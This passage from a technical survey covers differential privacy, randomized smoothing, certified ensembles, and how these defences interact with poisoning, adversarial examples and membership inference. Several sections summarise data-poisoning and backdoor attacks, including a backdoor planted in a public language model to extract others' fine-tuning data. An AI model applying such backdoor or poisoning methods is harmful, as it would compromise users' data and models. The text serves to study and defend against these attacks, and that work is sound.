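B is the number of private records in the group, and clip keeps each difference between −C and C. With temperature τ and at most T tokens, the text satisfies zero-concentrated DP with

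ρ = T × C² / (2 × B² × τ²).

Doubling the length of the text therefore doubles ρ, and doubling the number of records in the group cuts it to a quarter. At ε = 10, C can be about 0.6 for a group of seven records and a 500-token text, so one record changes a token's score by less than 0.1. Clipping at about 1 leaves more than 95% of the differences unchanged, while the full scores need a limit of about 8.

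Vinod and colleagues used a model with 1.1 billion weights to generate 1,000 hospital discharge summaries. They used MAUVE, which has a maximum score of 100%, to measure how closely the summaries resembled real ones. Summaries generated without any private records scored 68.6%. At ε = 10, summaries generated from groups of seven records scored 72.0% and those from groups of 31 scored 75.0%, while an earlier method needed groups of 127 to reach 70.1%. At ε = 1, the scores were 66.9% for groups of seven and 69.2% for groups of 31, so the private records added practically nothing.

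### Similar records and cheaper agreement

A group of unrelated records produces bland text, because the combined scores cannot follow any one of them. Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, put similar records in the same group. They found the groups' centres in public Wikipedia data, so the private records affected only a noisy count of each group's size, which added ε = 0.1 to the privacy loss.

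Similar records also lead to similar scores, so the median can replace the average. If there are at least three scores and all are identical, removing one leaves the median unchanged, so the choice of token reveals nothing about that record. As in PATE, the privacy loss is small when there is strong agreement.

Amin and colleagues tested their synthetic texts by training a classifier on them and measuring its accuracy on real texts.

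| Classifier's training text | AGNews (%) | Yelp reviews (%) | New York Times topics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text, no privacy | 93.8 | 97.5 | 91.9 |
| Earlier method, ε = 10 | 70.4 | 91.5 | 66.8 |
| With a better model and prompt, ε = 10 | 85.1 | 89.9 | 77.6 |
| With similar records grouped, ε = 10 | 85.5 | 90.6 | 79.6 |
| With grouping and medians | 86.8 (ε = 2.5) | 91.2 (ε = 2.3) | 79.7 (ε = 5.1) |

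On the two news datasets, most of the improvement came from using a model without instruction training and putting two examples in each prompt. Grouping added at most two points, and medians mainly lowered ε. But the ε for medians depends on the private data and the generated text, so it isn't comparable with the fixed ε in the other rows, and publishing its exact value raises the same problem as with PATE. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* also sets its noise according to how much an ensemble's members disagree, but it uses a different definition of privacy.

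### How much text the data allows

If each private record belongs to only one group, ε for the whole collection of synthetic texts is the same as for one text. The number of texts then cannot exceed the number of records divided by the group size. In the experiments by Vinod and colleagues, 311,000 discharge summaries in groups of 31 would allow about 10,000 synthetic texts. With 1,013 court cases, groups of 127 would allow only seven synthetic texts, and groups of seven would allow 144. Reusing records produces more text but increases ε.

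InvisibleInk also fixes the maximum length of each text in advance and reduces C to fit the privacy budget, so with a small budget its output is roughly what the public model would have written. An earlier method, which mixes the predictions from private data with those of a public model, sometimes used up its budget after about ten tokens when groups were small.

Using the synthetic texts, like querying PATE's student, adds no further privacy loss. A company can therefore generate synthetic versions of its private documents once and use only those in its retrieval system to answer unlimited questions, although the answers will lack any detail that appears in just one original document.

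## Voting over noisy copies of an input

Noise that hides one record in a dataset can also hide a small change to an image. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced PixelDP, which uses this idea and was the first defence to give certificates against adversarial examples on ImageNet. PixelDP treats an image as the dataset and its pixels as the records.

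### Pixels in place of records

Ordinary DP compares two datasets that differ by one record. PixelDP compares two images that are at most a distance L apart, where the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. The classifier adds enough random noise while processing an image to satisfy the (ε, δ) definition for any two such images. It does this many times and averages the scores for each label.

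The definition then limits what an attacker can do to those averages. If the winning label has an average score of a, an attack within the distance L leaves it with at least (a − δ)/e^ε. If the runner-up has b, the attack can raise it to at most e^ε × b + δ. The prediction therefore cannot change if

a > e^(2ε) × b + (1 + e^ε) × δ.

Suppose b is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. With ε = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.40, so a winner with an average score of 0.9 is certified. With ε = 1, it is 0.925, so the same winner narrowly fails to be certified. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so rare outcomes can shift an average by at most δ. The formula already accounts for this shift, so δ is not a chance of failure in this setting.

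Post-processing preserves DP, so the developer can add the noise anywhere before the final answer, as long as they can limit how much the earlier layers magnify a change. For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues put a small noisy network in front of an existing classifier and briefly trained the classifier to work with it. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 77.5% to 68.3%. The system certified correct answers for 59% of images against changes of up to 0.09. A change of that size could alter one pixel value by 23 steps out of 255, or a hundred values by about two steps each.

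### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a much larger guarantee for the same kind of defence. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common label. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, describe the smoothed classifier as an ensemble, although every member is the same model with different noise on its input.

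Cohen and colleagues did not use DP in their proof, but the guessing game behind Gaussian DP leads to the same formula. Two images a distance r apart, both covered in this noise, are as hard to tell apart as two bell curves r/σ standard deviations apart, so μ = r/σ. Suppose the model gives the top label to a share p₁ of noisy copies and the runner-up to a share p₂. An attack at distance r can lower the first share to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ) and raise the second to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + r/σ). The top label stays ahead as long as r is smaller than the certified radius,

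R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the two inverse normal values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. An attacker could change one pixel value by 163 steps, or a thousand values by five steps each, without changing the answer. For the same noise and shares, PixelDP's condition gives a radius of about 0.20 with the most favourable choice of ε and δ.

The formula assumes nothing about the model, so it works for models of any size and complexity. Cohen and colleagues also prove that a larger radius cannot be certified from the two shares alone, because for any attack longer than R, some classifier with exactly these shares changes its answer.

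In use, the defender calculates the radius around the image received, which an attacker may already have altered. Even so, if the original image lies within that radius, the smoothed classifier would have given it the same label. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, who broke the uncertified ensemble of network layers described earlier, list randomized smoothing as one of three established approaches to robustness, along with adversarial training and other certification methods.

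### Why certification takes thousands of copies

Nobody can calculate the shares exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate them. Cohen and colleagues first run the model on 100 noisy copies to find the likely winning label, then run it on 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that label appears. Fresh copies are necessary because a label that won the first round partly by luck would otherwise look more common than it is.

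From this count, the defender calculates a lower bound on p₁ that holds with 99.9% confidence. The runner-up's share can be at most one minus this bound, so the radius simplifies to σ × Φ⁻¹(lower bound). If the bound is one half or less, the system declines to answer.

The table applies this calculation to σ = 0.5.

| Noisy copies | Radius if 90% get the same label | Radius if all get the same label |
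|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 1.91 |
| No limit | 0.64 | No limit |

For an ordinary image, a few thousand copies are enough to obtain most of the available radius. Large radii need far more, because the defender has to rule out even a tiny share of copies receiving other labels. Going from 100,000 copies to a million raises the maximum radius only from 1.91 to 2.17.

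Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics processor. Predicting a label without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. At that setting, the smoothed classifier was right 65% of the time and gave no answer for 12% of images. An attacker can make the system give no answer much more often by altering images until the vote is nearly even.

Lecuyer and colleagues note that an attacker can raise the chance of getting a false certificate by submitting the same image many times. If the chance is 0.1% per attempt, the chance of at least one false certificate could reach 63% after a thousand attempts.

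### More noise and lower accuracy

The radius is proportional to σ, but adding more noise also hides more of what is in the picture. With σ = 0.25, the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues was 67% accurate on unaltered images and certified 49% of them at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, it certified 12% at a radius of 3, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%.

The loss would be much worse with an ordinary model. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that smoothed classifiers tend to do poorly because the underlying model is not robust to Gaussian noise. Developers therefore usually train the model on noisy images. They can instead put a separate network in front to remove the noise, so they can keep a model they already have.

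*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites work showing that smoothing also shrinks the regions of image space that a classifier assigns to its labels, which leads to unequal accuracy across classes. For example, if the images that a model labels as a rare bird species occupy a small region surrounded by that of a common species, most noisy copies of those images will fall outside the small region.

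### Averaging models before the vote

An ensemble can enlarge the radius without adding more noise. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, pass each noisy copy through several models, average their raw scores and count the label with the highest average as that copy's vote. The radius formula still applies to the ensemble because it holds for any classifier.

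The benefit comes from steadier scores. As the noise changes from copy to copy, so does a model's margin, the gap between the scores of its top label and the runner-up. Whenever the margin falls below zero, the copy votes for the wrong label. Averaging k similar models leaves the mean margin unchanged but multiplies its variance by

(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k,

where ζ is the correlation between the members' reactions to the same noise.

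Suppose there are two labels, σ is 0.5, and a single model's margin follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The model labels 84% of copies correctly, which gives a radius of 0.50. If ζ is 0.5, averaging three such models raises the radius to 0.61, and averaging ten raises it to 0.67. The radius cannot exceed 0.71 however many models are added, because they react to the noise in partly the same way. If the mean margin is negative, averaging makes the ensemble mislabel more of the copies.

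These members only have to react somewhat differently to random noise, so they do not need the elaborate diversity training of ADP or DVERGE. Horváth and colleagues found that training the same network from different random starting points was enough. Their test used 500 CIFAR-10 images, 100,000 noisy copies of each, and networks trained on noisy images.

| Noise σ | Models | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Certified at 0.25 (%) | At 0.5 (%) | At 1 (%) | At 2 (%) |
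|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 77.6 | 60.0 | 45.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 83.4 | 70.6 | 55.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 65.8 | 54.2 | 42.2 | 22.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 69.0 | 60.4 | 49.8 | 29.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 48.0 | 40.0 | 34.4 | 22.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 49.4 | 44.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 | 11.2 |

The zeros occur because sampling 100,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius above 3.8σ. Elsewhere, the ensemble was better at every noise level and more accurate on unaltered images. Gains were smaller for networks whose training had already made their predictions stable under noise. With one such training method at σ = 0.5, an ensemble of ten models raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 36.0% to 38.6%.

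Most of the improvement came from the first three to five members, as the variance formula predicts. An ensemble of five small networks had a larger average certified radius than one large network, with 79% as many weights in total.

### Running time

Certifying the 500 images took 4.1 hours with one model (about 30 seconds per image) and 41 hours with ten (about five minutes per image). A defender could use the same computation as the ensemble to run a single model on a million noisy copies of each image. For the σ = 0.5 models in the table, this raised the single model's certified accuracy at radius 1 only from 22.0% to 22.4%, while the ensemble reached 29.8%. The single model did better only at radius 2, which the ensemble could not certify with 100,000 copies.

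Horváth and colleagues also found two ways to save time when the defender knows the required radius in advance. Their program starts with 100 copies and stops if these settle whether the image can be certified. If not, it tries 1,000, then 10,000, then 120,000, and applies a stricter confidence level at each stage to allow for the repeated tests. It also runs the five best members of the ensemble first and skips the rest if those five agree.

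At σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.25, these changes made an ensemble of ten models 67 times faster, or about four seconds per image. A single model takes 30 seconds with the standard procedure and less than one second if it also samples in stages. When both sampled in stages, the ensemble certified 70.4% of images and the single model 66.0%, but the ensemble used five times as much computation.

### Other certified ensembles

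Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), however, found in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* that ordinary ensembles have only slightly higher certified robustness than a single model. They derived that an ensemble can be certified when its members have diverse gradients and large confidence margins, and designed a training method that encourages both. Their ensembles achieved higher certified robustness than earlier ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

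The method is computationally demanding. According to *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), the method starts with fully trained models and then trains them for as long again, using extra memory for the gradients. That paper instead attaches several output layers, or heads, to one network. With five heads, this network achieved a larger average certified radius on CIFAR-10 than Horváth and colleagues' ensemble of five separate networks.

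Some ways of combining certified models invalidate the certificate. A cascade tries its members in a fixed order and returns the first answer that a member can certify. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) shows that an attacker can sometimes change an answer the cascade has certified. For example, the first member may fail to certify a picture and the second may certify it as "cat", so the cascade returns "cat". If the picture is altered slightly, the first member may certify it as "dog", and the cascade returns "dog" without trying the second. Averaging the members' scores before the noisy vote avoids this problem because the certificate covers the whole ensemble.

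Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) built the most recent of these ensembles, *CEAR*, from five networks. Each learns from a teacher's label probabilities, softened to a different degree, and in the full version each also trains with a different amount of noise. The ensemble either gives more weight to members with higher certified accuracy or takes a type of median that limits the effect of outliers.

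On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the best version certified 51% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 46% for an earlier weighted ensemble and 37% for a single model. The gains were larger on TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs. At the same σ, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 9% to 17%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 28% to 42%.

These are clear gains over the models in the same tests, but the single CIFAR-10 model was a weak baseline. Horváth and colleagues certified 45.6% at that noise level and radius with one network of the same design, and 55.4% by simply averaging ten. Their five small networks reached 50.4%, about the same as CEAR.

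Sadig and colleagues report that 10,000 CIFAR-10 images took 33 seconds with one model and 162 to 171 seconds with CEAR, so running time grew with the number of ensemble members. These times cannot include processing 100,000 noisy copies of every image, which took Horváth and colleagues about 30 seconds per image. CEAR also adds noise to make gradients harder to follow, but this does not strengthen the certificate, which holds however well an attacker can follow the gradients.

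### Changes spread over every pixel

The certified radius measures the Euclidean distance between two images. Most of the attacks described so far can change every pixel value, but each only by a limited amount. If an image has n values and each changes by s, the distance is s × √n, so a radius of R covers a change of only R/√n to every value.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.64 protects against changing every value by about three steps out of 255. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so the same radius covers a change of less than half a step to each, and an ordinary image file can only store whole steps.

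A common test for CIFAR-10 models allows eight steps per value, which requires a radius of 1.74. The best ensemble that Horváth and colleagues tested certified 25% of images at a radius of 1.75, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 52%. The pair of adversarially trained models described earlier kept 52% accuracy under attack at eight steps, but there is no proof that a better attack would not lower it. On ImageNet, eight steps require a radius of about 12. At a radius of 3.5, the best result of Horváth and colleagues was 19% of images certified. The Roaccutane photograph, altered by up to 32 steps per value, would have required a radius of almost 50 at ImageNet resolution.

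Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledged this weakness from the start. An earlier defence on MNIST had certified 91.6% of images against changes of 0.1 to every pixel. PixelDP would have needed a radius of 2.8 to match it, but reached that accuracy only up to a radius of 0.19.

Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can also tolerate more noise. If an image is made four times as wide and high, each original pixel becomes a block of 16. Averaging each block reduces the noise to a quarter, so σ and the radius can be four times as large. The square root of n also grows by a factor of four, so the protection per pixel stays the same. This works for an enlarged copy of a small picture, but less well when the extra pixels carry fine details that the classifier needs, because averaging removes those too.

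Some changes fall outside these guarantees at any resolution. Rotating a picture slightly or putting a small sticker on a road sign can move the image a long way in pixel distance. Horváth and colleagues warn that their certificates do not yet extend to realistic changes, and that someone could mislead regulators by presenting the certificates as general protection.

### No privacy for the training data

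PixelDP borrows its definition from privacy research, but its noise hides only small differences between two versions of the image being classified. It does not protect the people whose records trained the model. Lecuyer and colleagues state that their training procedure is not differentially private. Training on noisy images does not make it private, because nothing limits how far one record's gradient can move the weights.

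Each answer from a private vote such as PATE's adds to the privacy loss, whereas extra noisy answers about an image only improve a smoothed classifier's estimate. A hospital that wanted both certified predictions and protection for its patients' records would have to train the underlying model with DP as well as smoothing it.

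## How each defence affects other attacks

Randomized smoothing does not protect the training data, but some defences affect attacks they were not designed for. DP training can weaken poisoning because it limits the influence of every record, including an attacker's. It may also make a model easier to fool with adversarial examples. Ensembles and adversarial training can both make membership inference more accurate.

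### What the DP guarantee proves about poisoning

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, derived a limit on poisoning from group privacy. They assign each possible model a cost, which is never negative and falls as the model gets closer to what the attacker wants. J is the average cost over the random choices made during training. Suppose training satisfies pure DP and the attacker inserts or removes k records. The probability that the cost exceeds any given value can then fall by a factor of at most e^(kε). Adding up these probabilities over all values gives the average cost, so that cannot fall by a larger factor either:

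J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(clean data).

An attacker has to change at least 47 records to cut their loss a hundredfold if ε is 0.1. If ε is 2, three records may be enough, because changing them can cut the loss by a factor of up to e⁶, or about 400.

If the cost is 1 when the model classifies a certain image correctly and 0 otherwise, J is the chance of a correct answer. Suppose J is 99% without poison. The chance of a wrong answer is similarly limited and can rise from 1% to at most e^(kε) × 1%. The table gives the tighter of the two limits for pure DP, and the corresponding limit for Gaussian DP, Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.99) − kμ).

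| Poisoned records | Lowest chance of a correct answer, pure DP with ε = 0.1 (%) | Pure DP with ε = 2 (%) | Gaussian DP with μ = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9 | 92.6 | 96.6 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 45.4 | 90.8 |
| 3 | 98.7 | 0.2 | 79.6 |
| 10 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A guarantee of μ = 0.5 corresponds to ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so a paper that reports only ε would give the same number for the last two columns. With three poisoned records, however, one of these guarantees is worthless and the other is still 80%. Against the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted, all three guarantees are practically worthless.

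*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gets better poisoning certificates for DP-SGD by using the whole privacy curve instead of one (ε, δ) pair. It also considers each combination of insertions and removals separately. For example, ten changes can be split into insertions and removals in 11 ways, and checking each one gives a tighter result than using one limit that covers them all.

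Differentially private training can certify robustness to data poisoning, but the certificates apply to the most common answer among many models trained with independent noise, because the noise may make any single model err. Training more models on the same data weakens privacy. If each model satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 0.5, a hundred of them together have μ = √100 × 0.5 = 5, which gives the training data practically no protection.

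Certificates from splitting or sampling the data are usually much larger than those from differential privacy. Jia and colleagues report that the differential privacy bound from Ma and colleagues certified nothing against 100 poisoned records, even on the easy task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s. Bagging certified most images against the same number of poisoned records on the task of telling all ten digits apart.

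### What clipping and noise achieve in practice

Known attacks do less damage than the proof allows. When Ma and colleagues attacked simple differentially private models, none of their attacks reached the limit set by their bound. They could not tell whether the attacks were too weak or the bound was too loose because it does not account for how the models learn.

*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) suggests why DP-SGD might help against data poisoning. Poisoned records tend to have larger gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. Clipping reduces the difference in size, and noise makes it harder for the poisoned gradients to push the model consistently in one direction.

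One attack plants a single subtly altered record, with its correct label, in the training data to make a model misclassify one chosen target. DP-SGD reduced the attack's success rate from 47% to 9% on shopping records and from 50% to 21% on CIFAR-10, where the model lost 15% of its original accuracy.

Attackers who planted several records did much better than those who planted one, because the clipped gradients add up. On the shopping records, at least about 95% of these attacks succeeded at every clipping norm, although the smallest norm raised the average number of records needed from 1.1 to 5.4. Adding enough noise cut the success rate to 7%, but the model lost three-quarters of its accuracy. Clipping did not help against a strong attack on overall accuracy, and at one setting it made the damage slightly worse.

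Some of the successful settings had too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee, so clipping may have been the main reason they worked. In *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, Oprea and Jagielski (2021) separated the effects of clipping and noise by testing a private training method without gradient clipping, and then clipping without noise. The models had to tell handwritten threes from fives after an attacker replaced five training records with mislabelled copies of a target image.

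Each defence's score is the model's extra loss on the target, compared with an ordinary model trained on clean data, scaled so that an undefended model scores 1 and a perfect defence scores 0. The private method had a median score of 27 at ε = 0.5 and 9 at ε = 2, far worse than an undefended model. Clipping alone scored 0.24 at its best setting and did better than an undefended model for 60% of the targets. The private method's scores include errors that its noise causes even without poison, so poisoning itself did not become 27 times as effective. Errors from noise still make the model less useful on the target image, just as errors from poison do.

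Attackers can get around clipping by planting records with small gradients. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, found that a standard backdoor had little measurable effect on training with clipping, even without noise. Their own attack shifts the model's weights in the direction where they normally vary least, so that a small change is easier to detect. In audits of DP-SGD, it gave lower bounds on ε about ten times as high as earlier attacks had.

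*HaS-Nets* (2020) describes a backdoor attack that softens the labels of its poisoned records, which probably makes their gradients smaller. The attack succeeded 63% of the time against DP-SGD with very little noise, compared with 10% to 20% for conventional backdoors. With much more noise, DP-SGD stopped a backdoor when 1% of the training records were poisoned, but the attack succeeded 85.9% of the time when 3% were poisoned.

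*Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) compared four private training methods on CIFAR-10. Two of them, ALIBI and LP-2ST, protect only the training labels. ALIBI adds noise to the labels and then estimates the original labels, while LP-2ST randomly replaces some labels with others to which an earlier model assigns high probability. Label noise should weaken the link between a backdoor's trigger and the label the attacker wants.

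The attacker put a small patch on 10% of the images in one class (about 500 images) and gave them a wrong label. The table gives each method's best accuracy when the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time.

| Training method | ε | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 2 | 88.7 |
| PATE without noise | no guarantee | 85.0 |
| ALIBI | 2, for labels only | 89.5 |
| LP-2ST | 0.9, for labels only | 79.9 |

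DP-SGD and ALIBI stopped this attack with little loss of accuracy compared with the undefended model's 91.2%. The privacy proof does not explain this result, because at ε = 2 it allows a change of 500 records to alter the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰⁰. When the attacker poisoned half the class, noiseless PATE had the best combination of accuracy and resistance. Its high voting threshold discards examples on which the teachers disagree. The experiments used a standard attack that was not adapted to any of these methods, so a more careful attacker might be more successful.

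Poisoning can also serve as a privacy attack. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) considers a publisher who plants a backdoor in a public language model and later uses it to extract other people's fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B with DP-SGD greatly reduced this extraction, even at ε = 100. But the model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 14.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 4.6% at ε = 100 and 1.2% at ε = 4.

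### Adversarial examples against private models

DP limits the effect of changing a training record, but its guarantee does not cover changes to an input. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) compared ordinary and private training (ε below 5) on MNIST. Neither model had any defence against adversarial examples.

| Test images | Ordinary training (%) | DP-SGD (%) |
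|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.1 | 96.5 |
| Altered by PGD, size 0.1 | 80.4 | 60.9 |
| Altered by PGD, size 0.2 | 10.2 | 4.4 |
| With artificial fog | 91.6 | 27.0 |

The gap was less than three percentage points on unaltered images but almost 20 under the weaker attack. Adding more noise made the private model less robust, and so did clipping to smaller values with the same amount of noise. The private model was also less robust to fog, so the problem is not confined to deliberate attacks.

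Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, offer a theory of why this happens. The noise in each training step leaves random patterns in the weights that are unrelated to the correct label and that an attacker can exploit. After T steps, these patterns add an error proportional to √T × d × σₙ, where d is the size of the input and σₙ is the noise per step.

In the linear model from Goodfellow and colleagues, the same small changes to the input alter the output more when the weights are larger. Random noise accumulated over T training steps increases the weights by an amount that grows with √T × σₙ, without improving the model's performance. The theory covers only small two-class networks. Xu and Chen also cite another recent analysis in which DP noise can help a network generalise when the data has many dimensions.

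In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022), Yuan Zhang and Zhiqi Bu replied that private models can be robust if developers choose the settings well and start from a pretrained model. At perturbation size 4/255, they reported 69% robust accuracy with DP at ε = 2 and 53% without DP. This is compatible with the theory, since large batches reduce the noise per step. But undefended classifiers usually keep almost no accuracy at that size under a strong attack, so the attack they used may have been too weak to measure either model's robustness.

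In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) found that private models were less robust under a broad range of attacks, but that poorly chosen DP settings can mask the gradients and make a model look safer in tests than it is. Adversarial examples also transferred better between private models than between private and ordinary ones, so a tester should include attacks prepared on another private model.

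Differentially private training often makes a model less robust to adversarial examples, though good settings can probably avoid much of this loss. A private model still needs a separate defence against these attacks.

### Why averaging can reveal membership

An ensemble can reveal which records it was trained on, even though averaging smooths out each member's peculiarities. If all the members train on the same records, they tend to agree on those records and disagree more often on new ones, and this difference shows in their averaged scores.

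Suppose an ensemble has five models, each right about 99% of training records and 80% of new ones, with independent errors and extreme confidence even when wrong. One model's confidence then doesn't help an attacker identify training records. An attacker who knows the correct label can do no better than guess that a record was in the training data whenever the model is right, which is correct 59.5% of the time if half the records are training records.

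The ensemble's average lets an attacker see whether all five models agree. If each model is right on 99% of training records and 80% of new ones, and their errors are independent, all five are right on about 95% of training records (0.99⁵) but only 33% of new ones (0.8⁵). An attacker who guesses that a record was in the training data only when the average confidence in its correct label is near the maximum is correct 81% of the time. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the actual increase in the attacker's accuracy should be smaller.

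In *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* (2021), Shahbaz Rezaei, Zubair Shafiq and Xin Liu tested how ensembling affects membership inference across a range of datasets and networks. When combining models improved accuracy, it also made membership inference more effective. The same happened with ensembles trained to encourage diversity. Regularisation and DP training reduced the leakage but also made the ensembles less accurate.

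Releasing only the winning label hides how many members agree. In the example, a majority vote is right about almost every training record and 94% of new ones, so an attacker who sees only whether the label is correct succeeds 53% of the time. The attack works less often than it does against a single member because the vote is nearly as accurate on new records as on training records. Hiding the scores does not guarantee protection, since attackers can still query altered versions of a record and see how easily the label changes.

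Training an ensemble's members on separate data limits how much the ensemble leaks about any one record, since a member that has memorised the record contributes only one vote or a small share of the average. But without noise this gives no differential privacy guarantee, because one record can still change the result of a close vote. Publishing the members' individual scores would remove even the informal protection of averaging.

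### The leak from adversarial training

Adversarial training fits a model to each training image and to slightly altered versions of it. The model can end up much more robust on its training images than on new ones, and an attacker can use that difference to guess which images were in its training data. An image is more likely to have been among them if a small alteration barely raises the model's loss on it.

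In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Liwei Song, Reza Shokri and Prateek Mittal used both this idea and ordinary membership inference to attack models trained with six defences. They found that the attacker's advantage (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) was up to 4.5 times as large as against undefended models. If an attack on an undefended model were right 55% of the time, its advantage would be 10 percentage points. An advantage 4.5 times as large would be 45 points, or a success rate of 72.5%.

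The size of the leak probably depends on how long training lasts. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that partway through adversarial training, robust accuracy starts to fall on new images while it keeps rising on the training images. Stopping early improves robustness on new images and narrows the gap between the two accuracies, so it should also reduce the leak, though it sets no upper limit on it.

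### Privacy and robustness in one model

A developer can combine DP-SGD with adversarial training without increasing ε. At each step, the program creates an adversarial version of each record using only that record and the current weights, then computes and clips the record's gradient as usual. Each record still contributes at most one clipped gradient per step. If the program used other private records to create the adversarial version, one person's data could affect several gradients and the privacy accounting would no longer hold.

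Wu and colleagues (2024), cited by Xu and Chen, found that DP-SGD makes the loss less smooth, which weakens the certificates from randomized smoothing if noise is simply added to the inputs of a finished private model. Their method, DP-CERT, instead trains on several noisy copies of each image and averages the copies' gradients before clipping, so that the image still counts as one record. On CIFAR-10, it certified up to 2.5 percentage points more images than the best earlier method with the same privacy guarantee.

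That comparison is between private methods and does not show how much accuracy a model loses when it has both guarantees. Each guarantee usually reduces accuracy on its own, so a model with both will probably be less accurate than a model with only one.

Other combinations cover poisoning and adversarial examples but not privacy. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* certifies predictions against an attacker who does both, such as by poisoning the training data and later adding a trigger to the input. One version trains N ensemble members on separate data and has them vote on noisy copies of the input image. An attacker who inserts or removes R training records can corrupt at most R of the N members, and the noise limits how much the trigger can change the votes of the rest.

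Suppose there are 100 members, the noise has σ = 0.5, and 95% of the votes go to one label. Without poisoning, the certified radius is 0.82. Under the paper's formula, it falls to 0.73 if the attacker changes ten records and 0.45 if they change thirty. Both protections depend on the winning label's lead in the vote, so a defender who wants more of one has to accept less of the other. This version uses no DP training, so it does not protect the privacy of the people in the data. Another version replaces the separate members with models trained by DP-SGD, but certifying its answers requires many models, and each one adds to the privacy loss.
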